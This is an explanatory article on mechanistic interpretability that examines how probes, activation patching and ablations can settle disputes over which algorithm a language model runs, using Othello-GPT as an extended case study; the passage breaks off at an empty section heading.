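# Disputes over which algorithm a language model runs, and what evidence from inside the model has settled

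## What it means to disagree about a model's algorithm

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and predicts what comes next. Its behaviour depends on its weights, the millions or billions of numbers that training adjusts to improve its predictions. Engineers design the training, but they do not write the steps the trained model uses to add two numbers or keep track of a game. An algorithm is a sequence of steps that computes a function, and different algorithms can compute the same function. So two researchers can agree about every answer a model gives and still disagree about which algorithm produces those answers.

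Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to settle such questions by examining what happens inside the network. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, contrasts this with behavioural study, which looks only at inputs and outputs. The best-studied disputes concern narrow tasks with checkable answers: predicting legal moves in the board game Othello, adding numbers that wrap around like the hours on a clock, combining permutations (reorderings of a list), ordinary addition, and picking up a pattern from examples in a prompt. These tasks are useful because researchers can write out the rival algorithms in full and work out where they differ.

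### Function, steps and parts

David Marr, a neuroscientist who worked on vision, held that a full account of an information-processing system has to cover three levels. The computational level concerns the system's function, meaning the problem it solves and what an ideal solution would be. The algorithmic level concerns the representations and steps that produce the solution. The implementation level concerns the parts that carry out those steps, such as nerve cells in a brain or artificial neurons in a network. Marr's *Visual Information Processing* argues that the study of the function is separate from the study of particular algorithms or hardware. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) applies the scheme to language models and illustrates it with bird flight. All birds obey the same aerodynamics, but species differ in how they flap and soar.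 A dispute about a model's algorithm is at the algorithmic level, and it easily goes wrong when one party is talking about the function or the parts.

Two programs can sum the whole numbers from 1 to n in different ways. One runs a loop that adds 1, then 2, then 3, keeping a running total that passes through 1, 3, 6, 10 and so on. The other uses the formula n(n+1)/2. For n = 100, it multiplies 100 by 101 to get 10,100 and halves the result. The programs give the same answer for every n, so no list of questions and answers can distinguish them. However, they compute different intermediate values, and changing those values partway through has different effects in each program.

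| | Loop | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| Answer for n = 100 | 5,050 | 5,050 |
| Intermediate value | 1,275 after fifty additions | 10,100 before halving |
| Answer if someone adds 7 to that value | 5,057 | 5,053.5 |
| Number of steps when n doubles | doubles | stays the same |

The loop carries the extra 7 unchanged through every later addition, while the formula program halves it to 3.5. Someone who believed that the formula program was a loop would search it for the partial sum 1,275, intending to change it, and would not find it. Timing the two programs would also tell them apart without looking inside, but timing is little help with a standard transformer, which passes every token through the same fixed number of layers whatever the question.

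### Inside a transformer

Most of the models in these disputes are transformers, the design behind current chat assistants. A transformer splits its input into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or, in a model of the game Othello, single moves. It then looks up each token's embedding, which is a vector (a list of numbers). The embedding is the starting value of the residual stream, the vector at each position to which every layer adds its output.

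Each layer normally adds to the stream twice. First, several attention heads work in parallel to move information between positions. For each position, a head computes how much weight to put on that position and each earlier one, then adds up information from them in those proportions and adds the result to the stream. The feed-forward layer, or MLP (multi-layer perceptron), comes next and works on each position separately. It multiplies the position's vector by one matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function (in the original transformer, negative numbers become zero), multiplies by another matrix and adds the result to the stream. After the last layer, a final matrix turns the vector into logits, the raw scores of the candidate next tokens, and a standard formula turns the logits into probabilities.

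Leaving out some rescaling along the way, the final vector is a plain sum:

final vector = embedding + (attention output + MLP output), added up over all layers

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) is the main source for this view of the residual stream as a shared channel that every component reads from and writes to. It lets a researcher ask how much one head contributed to one logit. The contributions are summed, but they are not independent, because each layer computes its own from what the earlier layers have written.

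A network's activations are the numbers it computes while processing an input. If a transformer summed numbers with a loop, the running total would have to be somewhere in its activations. The total would not be labeled, and it might well be spread across hundreds of activations that also encode other things. Researchers therefore need special methods to find it, and each method supports only some conclusions.

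### What each kind of evidence can show

A model's outputs are the easiest evidence to collect, and its wrong answers are often the most useful. Ku and colleagues report that GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, counted the letters in a list correctly 97% of the time when the answer was 30 but only 17% of the time when it was 29. They attribute the gap to 30 being more common in text. A procedure that adds one for each letter should be about as accurate for 29 as for 30, so the errors are strong evidence against that procedure, though they don't show what the model does instead. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) think the field undervalues this sort of work, and they recommend mapping edge cases and patterns of breakdown as behavioural "signatures" of particular algorithms.

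Different algorithms can make the same error, however. A loop that stops one step early returns 4,950 for the sum of the integers from 1 to 100, and so does a program that uses the formula n(n+1)/2 but has n−1 typed in place of n+1. For some pairs of systems, behaviour gives no clue at all. In *The price of knowing how a network computes*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) built two systems that respond to every input with exactly the same output probabilities at a fixed delay. One is a network whose units feed back into one another, and the other is a one-way chain. Trials that only set the input and read the output at that delay can't distinguish them, however many are run. Recording a single interior unit gives odds of 20 to 1 on which system it is in about 17 trials.

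**Probes** are small classifiers that researchers train to read a chosen quantity from activations; a linear probe uses only a weighted sum of the activations. If a probe can recover the running total, the activations contain information about it, but the network may not use that information. Barez and colleagues point out that activations can contain leftovers from earlier processing that no later layer uses.

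A powerful probe may also compute a quantity itself rather than find it in the model. Suppose a program stores only a counter, k. A probe that can multiply could report the partial sum, k(k+1)/2, with perfect accuracy, though the program never computes it. *Probing Classifiers* (2021), a review of the method, reports that researchers usually respond by preferring linear probes, because these are thought more likely to find features the network itself uses. Another safeguard is a control task, in which researchers give the inputs random labels, train a second probe on those, and measure how far the real probe outperforms it. Even a probe that passes these checks shows only what the activations represent, not how the network uses that representation, and *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) treats the two questions as separate kinds of study.

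**Interventions** test whether a model uses the information in its activations. A researcher changes activations during a run and checks whether the output changes as an account predicts, just as adding 7 to the running total should yield 5,057. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes the most common form, in which the researcher overwrites some activations with ones saved from a run on a different input. If those activations carry the answer to a sub-problem, the output should change to match the other input. An ablation is a cruder intervention that removes a component or replaces its output with an uninformative value.

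When an intervention changes the output in the predicted way, that is good evidence that the network uses the activations in question, at least under that intervention. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) notes, for example, that setting a component's output to zero can cause disruptions that never occur in normal operation. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) lists three choices that affect the outcome and that researchers often leave unstated: the replacement value, the measure of success, and the set of inputs that supplies the replacements. A patch can even succeed by activating a pathway that is normally inactive.

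A null result is even weaker evidence, since a second pathway may do the same job as the one the researcher removed. Few positive results are complete, either. Barez and colleagues estimate that a circuit, the subset of components and connections that researchers credit with a task, typically accounts for 60–80% of the variation in the behaviour. A different method could be running alongside it and account for some of the rest.

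Reading the weights is the most promising approach, because the weights and the architecture together determine what the network does on every input, including inputs nobody has tried. The architecture alone is not enough. *Specific Algorithmic Interpretability of Neural Networks* (2026) stresses that a network whose layout matches the structure of an algorithm need not run that algorithm after training. *Mathematical Informatics* (2026) observes that the complete list of a network's matrices might itself count as an algorithm. Anyone with access to the weights already has that list, but it is too long to be useful. Researchers who disagree about a model's algorithm want a far shorter description that still matches what the matrices do, and they have come closest to finding one in very small networks.

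Comparing networks from separate training runs shows how widely a finding applies. He et al. examined ten runs of Pythia-160m, a small language model, that differed only in the random seed. The task was to complete sentences such as "Anna and Tom went to the shop, and Tom gave a book to", where the right answer is the name that appears once. All ten networks scored between 91% and 99%. For each network, the researchers looked for the smallest set of attention heads that, when patched from another prompt, switched the answer more than 90% of the time. Two networks needed only one head, four needed two, and three needed three. For the last network, the smallest set the search found had five heads.

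These results make it risky to infer from one trained network how transformers in general do a task, but they don't show that the ten networks run different algorithms. Five heads in one network may divide up the steps that a single head performs in another, in which case the networks differ in their components but not in their algorithm. Barez and colleagues similarly distinguish weak universality, in which separately trained networks learn the same algorithms but encode them differently, from strong universality, in which the encodings also converge. They find more support for the weak form. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) offers a more direct procedure, which estimates whether two networks share an interpretation without first interpreting either.

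### Predictions that separate rivals

So much evidence is available that it is easy to collect findings that fit a favoured account but would fit its rival equally well. High accuracy is one such finding, and the discovery that ablating a component hurts performance is often another. A more useful finding bears out a discriminating prediction, which is one that follows from one account and that its rival rules out or makes unlikely. An answer of 5,057 after the tampering distinguishes the two summing programs, whereas 5,050 fits both. Assessing a dispute therefore means identifying what each account predicts that its rival does not, and checking whether anyone has observed it.

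Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026) state in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* that an experiment can tell two hypotheses apart only if they disagree about some internal state that the experiment produces. Suppose that head B reads the output of head A. A researcher who patches one head at a time either changes A and lets B respond normally, or changes B and leaves A alone. No run combines a changed A with B held at a value it would not have reached by itself. If two accounts differ only about what happens in that combination, single-head measurements cannot distinguish them.

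Kadu and colleagues used 185 runs on three language models to check how much this matters in practice. In 171 of them, the interaction was more than ten times as visible (in mean square) when both sites changed at once. They also ran the missing test on one well-known connection in GPT-2 small, an OpenAI model from 2019. The later head's effect barely depended on the earlier head, shifting by 2.62% of its typical size in the median run. The usual assumption seems to have been harmless in that case, though the single-head measurements could not have shown this.

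### How a dispute can end

Experiments have settled some disputes by testing incompatible predictions from the competing accounts and showing that one account was wrong. Such a result applies to the networks and inputs tested, and extending it to other models requires further evidence.

Other disputes stay open because there isn't enough evidence. The accounts really conflict, but either nobody has run the experiment that would distinguish them, or the results so far fit both. Philosophers call the second case underdetermination. A better experiment would often resolve it, though there are also proofs that explanations of a network need not be unique.

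The two accounts in a dispute can also turn out to be compatible. One party may have described the function and the other the steps, or both may have described the same steps at different levels of detail. For example, "multiply 50 by 101" and "add 101 to itself fifty times" conflict only if the dispute is about how the multiplication is done. Williams and colleagues argue that researchers too readily assume a single true way of dividing a network into parts, when the best division depends on what the explanation is for. That seems right about the level of detail, but an account is still wrong if it predicts that adding 7 to the intermediate value will give 5,057 and the model gives a different number.

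Accounts can also be compatible because they hold for different inputs. A program might store the answers for n up to 10 and use the formula for larger n. A researcher who tested it only on small numbers would report a lookup table, and one who tested it only on large numbers would report a formula. Each would be right about the inputs they tried.

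## Othello: move statistics or a representation of the board

Othello is a board game in which two players, one with black discs and one with white, compete on a grid of 64 squares. Four discs start in the centre, two of each colour, and black moves first. On each turn a player places a disc on an empty square so that it traps one or more of the opponent's discs in a horizontal, vertical or diagonal line between the new disc and another of the player's own. The trapped discs then flip to the player's colour. A player who has no such move passes, and the game ends when neither player can move.

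A written record of a game lists only the squares the players chose. Suppose D4 and E5 start black and D5 and E4 start white, with letters for rows and numbers for columns. Black can open with C5, which traps the white disc on D5 against the black disc on E5. D5 turns black, but the record shows only "C5". A reader has to replay the game to work out what colour D5 is thirty moves later.

*From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) sorts illegal moves into three kinds: a disc on an occupied square, a disc that traps nothing, and a move that would be legal on the other player's turn. A model can easily avoid occupied squares without representing the board, because they are the centre four and any square already in the move record. The other rules depend on the discs' colours, which depend on all the flips so far. Explaining how a model predicts legal moves therefore mostly means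 explaining how it handles colour.

### The two accounts and the first model

In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Li, Hopkins and colleagues used Othello to test two accounts of how language models make predictions. Sceptics had argued that a network trained only to predict the next word might do well by storing "surface statistics", a long list of correlations that does not reflect the process behind the text. The rival account is that such a network can develop a world model, an internal representation of the state of that process, and use it to make predictions. On the first account, a model trained on Othello has learned which moves tend to follow which others. On the second, it works out the state of the board, meaning which disc is on which square, and predicts moves from that.

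Li and colleagues trained Othello-GPT, an eight-layer transformer, on 20 million games of random legal moves. The model's vocabulary has 60 tokens, one for each square except the four in the centre. Nothing in the input indicates that C5 is next to D5, that there are two players, or that a board exists. On games outside the training set, the model's top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training.

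The top prediction is a lenient measure, since the model only has to pick one legal move. Cao and colleagues added up the probability that the model gives to all illegal moves. This total stays low for most of the game but reaches 7.1% by move 58.

The simplest version of the statistics account is that the model has memorised games. To test this, Li and colleagues removed every game that opens with C5, one of four possible openings and so a quarter of the game tree, and trained a new model on 20 million of the remaining games. Its top prediction was illegal only 0.02% of the time on games it had never seen, so it can't have been recalling whole games. However, accuracy alone could not rule out subtler versions of the statistics account, because short patterns of moves recur after every opening, and a model that had learned enough of them might cope with a new one.

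### Reading the board and editing it

If the model represents the board, the colour of each disc should be encoded somewhere in its activations. Li and colleagues trained probes to read each square as black, white or empty from the residual stream. They used both linear probes and non-linear probes with one hidden layer. As a baseline, they trained the same probes on a network with random weights. They also probed a second model, trained on about 110,000 championship games instead of the synthetic ones. The table gives the lowest error at any layer.

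| Network | Linear probe | Non-linear probe |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights | 26.7% | 25.4% |
| Trained on championship games | 23.6% | 9.4% |
| Trained on synthetic games | 20.4% | 1.7% |

Always answering "empty" gives an error of about 47%. Probes on the random network do better than that, so even this network preserves a good deal of information about the moves. Adding a hidden layer to the probe barely reduces the error on the random network but cuts it to a twelfth on the synthetic model. The non-linear probe is therefore unlikely to be computing the board from the moves itself, because it would then do equally well on any network that preserved the moves.

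To find out whether the model uses this information, Li and colleagues edited the board inside the model and checked whether the predictions followed. Each test went like this:

1. They ran the model on an unfinished game and used the non-linear probe to read the board from the activations at the last position.
2. They picked one square and a new state for it, such as black instead of white on E6. The rules give a different set of legal moves for the edited board.
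3. They kept the probe fixed and adjusted the activations in small steps until the probe read the edited board.
4. They let the model compute its next layer. Attention brings in information from earlier positions, which still reflect the original board, and this can undo part of the edit. So they repeated the adjustment after each remaining layer.
5. They took the model's N highest-ranked moves, where N is the number of legal moves on the edited board, and counted the legal moves that were missing and the illegal ones that had got in.

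Each adjustment in the third step is gradient descent applied to the activations:

x′ = x − α · ∂L(p(x), B′)/∂x

Here x is the activation vector, p(x) is the probe's output, B′ is the edited board, L measures how far p(x) is from B′, and α is the step size.

If the model predicts moves from the board, its predictions should switch to the moves that are legal on the edited board. If it relies on correlations between moves, there is no reason for them to switch, because the moves in the input haven't changed. Over 1,000 tests, Li and colleagues found an average of 0.12 errors when they compared the new predictions with the edited boards, and 2.68 when they compared the original predictions with the same boards. Each illegal move in the top N counts as one error and the legal move it displaces counts as another, so an average of 0.12 means that at least 94% of tests had no errors.

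A second set of 1,000 tests used boards that no sequence of legal moves can produce. The average was 0.06 errors, against a baseline of 2.59. This result is the hardest to explain by move statistics, because no game in the training data led to these boards and the model could not have learned which moves tend to follow them.

Gradient descent against a flexible probe is powerful enough that it might push activations into states that have little to do with how the model normally works. In the blog post *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*, Nanda accepted the result as strong evidence but suspected that anyone who understood the encoding could edit it much more simply.

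### Mine and yours instead of black and white

Linear probes had done so badly that Li and colleagues concluded the model's encoding of the board was non-linear "in an essential way". This conclusion mattered beyond Othello because many interpretability methods assume that a network represents each feature as a direction in its activations, so that a weighted sum is enough to read it. If that assumption holds, a researcher can also split the reading into contributions from each head and layer, as with a logit. A model that used a thoroughly non-linear code would be much harder to analyse.

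According to Nanda, the interpretability researcher Chris Olah predicted that the non-linear probe was doing some computation of its own on top of a linear encoding. Martin Wattenberg, one of Li's co-authors, thought the encoding itself was non-linear.

Nanda found the answer by looking at individual neurons. One neuron in layer 5 seemed to respond on odd-numbered moves when D1 was white and E2 was black, and on even-numbered moves when the colours were the opposite. Black and white take turns, so one description covers both cases if "mine" means the colour of the player about to move and "yours" means the other colour. Nanda then trained linear probes on only the odd or only the even moves. They were almost perfectly accurate on the kind of move they were trained on, and fairly accurate on the other kind once black and white were swapped in their output.

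Two squares from the start of a game show why the choice of labels matters. Black opens with C5, and white replies with E6, which traps the black disc on E5 and flips it to white.

| | After black's C5 (white to move) | After white's E6 (black to move) |
|---|---|---|
| Colour of D4 | black | black |
| D4 for the player to move | yours | mine |
| Colour of E5 | black | white |
| E5 for the player to move | yours | yours |

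Suppose the model stores one number for D4, +1 for "mine" and −1 for "yours". If the disc there is black, the number is +1 on black's turn and −1 on white's. A linear probe that classifies positive numbers as black will be right on black's turns and wrong on white's, and reversing the sign only swaps the turns on which it fails. Adding whose turn it is as a second input doesn't help, because a weighted sum adds the same amount for the turn whichever disc is there. The correct rule is that a disc is black if it is "mine" on black's turn or "yours" on white's. This is an exclusive-or, which no weighted sum can compute. A probe with a hidden layer can compute it, and Nanda guessed that the non-linear probe had been doing this.

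Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, tested the idea systematically on the same trained model. Linear probes reached at most 75.0% accuracy with the labels black and white, and 99.6% with mine and yours. Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023), in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, trained their own model and got 75.8% and 99.5%. Both groups also found attention heads that attend only to the current player's past moves, or only to the opponent's. These heads are evidence for the division into mine and yours that doesn't rely on a probe.

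Editing the board became much simpler too. Nanda and colleagues took the direction that a linear probe had learned for, say, "this square is mine" and added it to the residual stream at each layer:

x′ = x + α · v

In this formula, v is the direction and α is how far to push along it. In 1,000 tests that flipped a disc's colour, this edit cut the average number of errors from 2.72 to 0.10, compared with 0.12 for the gradient method. Erasing discs by adding the "empty" direction cut the average from 2.73 to 0.02. Because the edit is so simple, the method itself is unlikely to have produced the effect.

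This settled that part of the dispute in Olah's favour. The measurements of Li and colleagues were correct, and no linear probe can reliably read black and white from this model. But it was a mistake to infer that the board had no simple linear form, because black and white were just the labels the researchers had chosen.

Nanda and colleagues describe the danger as "projecting our preconceptions" and give an example from physics. Suppose a network computes gravitational force, and one of its neurons holds the square of the distance between two objects. Newton's law uses the squared distance, so that is the natural quantity for the calculation, and the neuron represents it linearly. A researcher who probes for distance would still call the representation non-linear. When a probe fails, the information may be missing, or the network may encode a different variable from the one the researcher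 had in mind. Few people would have thought to try "mine" and "yours" from the failed probe alone, and the idea came from a close look at one neuron.

*Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) tested whether the model contains a second copy of the board. A linear probe after layer 5 was 99.4% accurate. After the researchers removed the directions it used, a newly trained probe was only 33% accurate, which is chance for three options. So there is no second linear copy at that layer, although this test can't rule out a non-linear one.

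In *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026) examined how the directions relate to one another. A full set of linear probes has 192 directions, one for each combination of 64 squares and three states. Lee and colleagues built these from one shared set of vectors for the squares and another for the states, and could still read the board with 99% accuracy using only 57.5% as many parameters. Edits based on their probe left almost no errors, even when they changed several squares at once. Describing the encoding as linear is therefore correct but incomplete.

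### How much of the board a probe can get for free

An accuracy of 99% needs a point of comparison, because much of the board is easy to work out. Nanda and colleagues found that, after just the first layer's attention heads, a probe could tell empty squares from full ones with 98.9% accuracy. The heads only have to pass on which squares have already been played. With that information, a probe can classify the empty squares correctly even if the model doesn't represent the colour of any piece.

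Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, proposes a way of allowing for this. The idea is to measure how well a predictor can do from a deliberately limited description of the input, without access to the model. Garg calls this score the floor. The ceiling is the best possible score, which for Othello is 100%, because the moves fully determine the board. What matters is how much of the gap between the two a probe recovers:

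share recovered = (probe accuracy − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

Garg wanted to know how much of the board can be predicted without computing flips, using descriptions of each square that varied in detail. The most limited description gave only the number of moves so far and the square's location. A fuller one added whether either player had played on the square in the last four moves, and how far the square was from the latest move. The fullest recorded whether anyone had ever played on the square, which player it was, and how long ago. This amounts to the board as it would look if discs never changed colour.

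| Source of the prediction | Black, white or empty | Mine, yours or empty |
|---|---|---|
| Commonest answer | 46% | 46% |
| Move number and location | 62% | 62% |
| Adding recent moves | 66% | 66% |
| Adding who played where, without flips | 80% | 81% |
| Linear probe on the model | 74% | 99% |
| Non-linear probe on the model | 89% | 98% |

The linear probe for black and white is worse than a predictor that ignores flips and doesn't use the model's activations. Garg also trained a linear probe on the activations and the no-flip description together. For black and white, it did no better than a probe on the description alone. For mine and yours, adding the activations gained 18 percentage points, and the linear probe on the activations alone recovered 92% of the gap. So the activations do encode the effects of flips, in terms of mine and yours.

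In Garg's analysis, the non-linear probe for black and white recovers only 45% of the gap. This is probably an underestimate, because Garg trained each probe on only about 4,700 positions. Measured against the same floor, the 98.3% accuracy that Li and colleagues reported corresponds to roughly nine-tenths of the gap. Their conclusion still holds, but the random-network baseline made the test look easier to interpret than it was. A non-linear probe gets about 74% from a random network and Garg's no-flip predictor gets 80%, so a probe could beat the random network by several points without any information about flips.

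The floor also depends on what the description leaves out. Garg notes that a predictor with some rough rules for guessing flips would score higher, which would lower the share that the probes recover. Nanda and colleagues have evidence on flips that doesn't depend on a floor. They trained a linear probe to pick out the discs that had flipped on the latest move, and it scored as high as 97% on F1, a measure that penalises both misses and false alarms. Subtracting the "flipped" direction for one disc cut the average number of errors from 1.69 to 0.49, though editing the colours themselves had a more complete effect.

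A model may not use information that a probe can read from it, even when the probe beats a demanding baseline. Hazineh and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer, and about 95% of its predicted moves were legal. A linear probe could read the board from it about as well as from the first layer of a deeper model, where accuracy was around 91%. But editing the board representation in the one-layer model did not change its predictions accordingly. Edits in the last two layers of their eight-layer model also had no effect, even though probes were close to their most accurate there.

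A transformer's structure can explain these failures. A legal move requires an opponent's disc on one square and a disc of one's own further along the line. Checking both conditions takes a non-linear step, and only the final matrix remains after the last layer, so an edit made there comes too late to affect the check. Li and colleagues gave a similar explanation for why their own edits failed when they started in the deepest layers. A four-layer model with one attention head per layer did respond to edits, so the board representation can play a causal role in quite a small network.

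### Other models and other training games

Most of this evidence comes from one small model design. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, repeated the training with seven language models: GPT-2, BART, T5, Flan-T5, Llama 2, Mistral and Qwen2.5. After training on the full synthetic data, all seven predicted the next move with an error rate below 0.1%. Pretraining on ordinary language did not help, and it often slightly hurt performance when data was scarce. When the models had to predict two moves in a row, their error rates rose to between 2.8% and 6.2%.

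Yuan and Søgaard were dissatisfied with probes, partly because a probe can pick up on accidental correlations and partly because it examines each square separately, so they used a method from machine translation instead. They gave two models the same unfinished games, took the final-layer vectors from each, and looked for a single linear map that would turn one model's vectors into the other's. In one version, they supplied pairs of vectors from the same position. In the other, they supplied no pairs, and the map was trained to make the two sets of vectors indistinguishable to a trained classifier. They then measured how closely the mapped vectors matched the other model's, with 100% meaning that they point in the same direction. The scores ranged from 69% to 93% with pairs and from 73% to 97% without.

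This method doesn't require researchers to decide beforehand which variable to look for, so it avoids the problem that the first linear probes had. But two models would also have similar activations if both had stored the same statistics about moves, or the same record of who played where. The comparison doesn't read a board from the models or edit one, so it doesn't test any prediction on which the two accounts differ. It is therefore hard to accept Yuan and Søgaard's view that their results are much stronger evidence for a world model than the earlier work.

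The models that Yuan and Søgaard compared had also been trained on only 20,000 games, and at that stage they chose an illegal move 27% to 38% of the time on the synthetic games, so whatever they had in common was not a reliable grasp of the rules. The replication does show that many kinds of transformer can learn to play legally, but the evidence that they do so by representing the board still comes mainly from edits to Othello-GPT and closely related models.

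The training games also matter. The championship model that Li and colleagues trained made illegal top predictions 5.17% of the time. Different orders of moves can lead to the same position, and a model that predicts from the board should then make the same predictions. Cao and colleagues describe a test by Vafa and colleagues in which the championship model failed to do this. It would predict a move after one opening but reject it after another that led to the same board. When the researchers replaced even a small fraction of its moves with other legal ones, most of the games it then produced were invalid. The synthetic model, trained on random play, did not have this problem. Human experts play a narrow range of openings and replies, so a model can predict many championship moves from correlations between moves, which are far fewer in random games.

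The edits rule out the claim that the model trained on random games relies only on move statistics, but they don't show that the board is all it uses. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025) defines world models to include approximate ones, and treats Othello-GPT as a case where a world model explains only part of the behaviour and brittle heuristics account for some of the rest. Nanda and colleagues had already noticed that, late in the game, the model often computes the legal moves before the layer where the full board becomes readable.

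## Othello: one board-tracking procedure or many local rules

Othello-GPT's activations encode the board, and editing that encoding changes the moves the model predicts. These findings don't settle how the model works out the board from a list of moves, or whether it always uses the board to predict moves. The two main accounts are that the model runs a single board-tracking procedure and that it uses many local rules.

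On the first account, the model runs a two-stage procedure in which earlier layers compute who holds each square and later layers use the result to find the legal moves. The best evidence is how well the edits work, even on boards that no real game could produce. This is hard to explain unless the later layers all use one shared record of the board.

According to the second account, known as the "bag of heuristics", the model has no general procedure for either stage, only a large number of local rules. Each rule concerns a few particular squares and may be right only most of the time. Some rules push the reading of a square towards "mine" or "yours", and others make a move more or less likely. Their effects add up, so the board that a probe reads is the sum of many small contributions. The account's proponents treat it as a best guess and accept that a more compact algorithm might be running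 alongside the rules.

### What eight layers allow

A person following a game takes the current board, applies the next move and gets a new board. Othello-GPT can't do this for a whole game, because a layer can only use what earlier layers have computed at previous positions. Suppose the board after move 29 were ready at the end of the fifth layer. The position for move 30 could first read it in the sixth layer, move 31 could use that result in the seventh, and move 32 in the eighth, leaving no layer for move 33. Nanda and colleagues note that updating the board move by move would take one layer per move, and a game can have 60 moves.

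Under either account, the model therefore has to compute most of the flips in parallel. The first account can still be true if the model has a compact way to compute the whole board in a few steps. But there is good reason to expect a transformer of this size to estimate squares in early layers and correct the estimates in later ones, roughly as the second account describes.

### Rules in single neurons

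*Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* gives an example of a local rule from earlier work on the model. Neuron 421 in layer 1 (counting from 0) follows this rule:

if A4 was just played, and B4 and C4 are both occupied, push B4, C4 and D4 towards "yours"

A4 is on the edge of the board, and B4, C4 and D4 run from it towards the centre. D4 is one of the four starting squares, so it always holds a disc. If the player who took A4 trapped the discs on B4 and C4, that player now holds B4, C4 and D4, because D4 either already held one of that player's discs or was trapped too. The opponent moves next, so the three squares are "yours" from the opponent's point of view.

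The rule can go wrong because it doesn't check who held those squares. Suppose B4, C4, D4 and E4 all belong to the opponent and F4 is empty. The move to A4 traps nothing on that line, but it may still be legal because it traps a disc on B5 against one on C6. The neuron would then push three squares the wrong way, and other parts of the model would have to correct the error. A general flipping procedure would look for the far end of the line before changing anything, and it would apply to every line on the board, not just one.

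To find such rules systematically, *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons* used decision trees, which make predictions through a series of yes-or-no questions. For each neuron in the feed-forward layers, the researchers trained a tree to predict the neuron's activation from the board, the latest move and the discs it flipped. They limited each path through a tree to four questions. A path can be written as a rule, such as "C1 is empty, D2 is yours and E3 is mine". Those conditions make C1 a legal move along that diagonal.

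In layer 5, the trees explained more than 70% of the variation in activation for 913 of the 2,048 neurons, or 45%. The other neurons may take part in computations spread over many neurons, or they may follow rules that need more than four questions. The researchers also replaced the well-explained neurons with the outputs of their trees, and the model still predicted legal moves accurately. When they removed the same neurons or fixed them at their average activation, performance fell sharply, most in layers 5 and 6. So the trees capture most of what the rest of the network uses from these neurons.

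The researchers also ran a finer test of whether the neurons are as specialised as their rules suggest. For each of the 60 playable squares, they chose two patterns that make the move legal, one along a diagonal and one along a row or column. They set the neurons that matched one pattern to zero, then compared positions where the move was legal through that pattern with positions where it was legal through the other.

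| Effect on the move | Legal through the removed pattern | Legal through the other pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Average fall in probability | 5.7 points | 3.1 points |
| Probability falls below 10% of its original value | 28.7% of cases | 9.4% |
| Probability falls below 1% of its original value | 5.8% of cases | 1.5% |

The neurons are clearly specialised, and more so away from the centre. Leaving out the 12 squares next to the starting discs changes the last row to 7.7% and 0.76%. However, when the neurons thought to be responsible for a move were removed, the move kept more than a tenth of its original probability in about seven cases out of ten. The researchers conclude that the model has other ways of predicting these moves, which their method missed.

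### Whether the accounts exclude each other

The rules in layers 5 and 6 are stated in terms of squares that are "mine", "yours" or "empty", so they seem to take the board as input. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons* interprets them as operating on an internal model of the board. On this reading, the local rules are how the model carries out the second stage of the first account.

The trees alone can't establish this, because the researchers gave them the true board. The researchers also tried trees that used the model's own board, as read by probes, and these did about equally well. But the two boards are nearly always the same, so this doesn't show which one a neuron depends on. The better evidence is again that editing the model's board changes its moves.

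Finding hundreds of local rules doesn't rule out a general algorithm. A short loop can check for legal moves in Othello. For each empty square and each of eight directions, it steps over the opponent's discs and checks whether the next disc is one's own. There are 960 combinations of playable square, direction and number of trapped discs. A chip that checked them all at once would need 960 small circuits, each wired to particular squares. Someone who examined the circuits one at a time would find only local rules, although together they carry out the loop exactly.

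A transformer is much more like this chip than like the loop, so even an exact procedure would need neurons that detect a legal diagonal. Those neurons are therefore weak evidence for a bag of heuristics. Neuron 421 is better evidence, because its rule makes mistakes that an exact procedure wouldn't be expected to make. But the rule could still be a rough first guess within a procedure that reliably ends with the right board.

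The two accounts conflict over whether the model computes every prediction from an internal representation of the board. If it does, it should not be able to identify the legal moves before that representation is complete.

### Legal moves before the board

Nanda and colleagues tested this by finding, for each position, the earliest layer at which linear probes classified all 64 squares correctly. They also found the earliest layer at which the model's top N moves were all legal, where N is the number of legal moves in that position. To get moves from an intermediate layer, they applied the model's final matrix to the residual stream there, skipping the remaining layers.

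In the first half of the game, the model generally had the board right at an earlier layer than the legal moves, or at the same layer. From about move 30, it sometimes had the legal moves right first, and this became more common towards the end of the game.

One possible explanation is that the model had all the squares it needed and only a few irrelevant ones were wrong. Nanda and colleagues therefore repeated the test with looser standards. One version required only 90% of the board to be correct, and another required the probes to be right only about the smallest set of squares that makes each legal move playable. The legal moves still sometimes appeared before the board met these standards.

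Late in the game, legal moves are easy to predict without knowing the discs' colours. After 56 moves only four squares are empty, and often most or all of them are legal. If all four are, a model that ranks empty squares above full ones will get the top four right. As described in the previous section, Othello-GPT can tell empty squares from full ones after the first layer's attention heads. Nanda and colleagues suggest that it may combine this with other simple features, such as whether a square is surrounded by the current player's discs.

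But the model still uses the board at this stage. In 1,000 tests on positions after move 30, editing the board cut the average number of errors from 1.988 to 0.112. Nanda and colleagues offer two explanations. The model may have several circuits for predicting moves, only some of which use the board. Or it may make a quick prediction in its early layers and refine it once the board is available.

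A strict version of the first account, in which the model works out legal moves only from a fully computed board, is probably wrong for the second half of the game. A weaker version, in which the board is one input among several, could still be right. The probes also become less accurate late in the game, and Nanda and colleagues could not tell why. The model may compute the board less accurately because it has shortcuts, or it may have learned shortcuts because it has trouble computing the board.

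### Different routes to the same board

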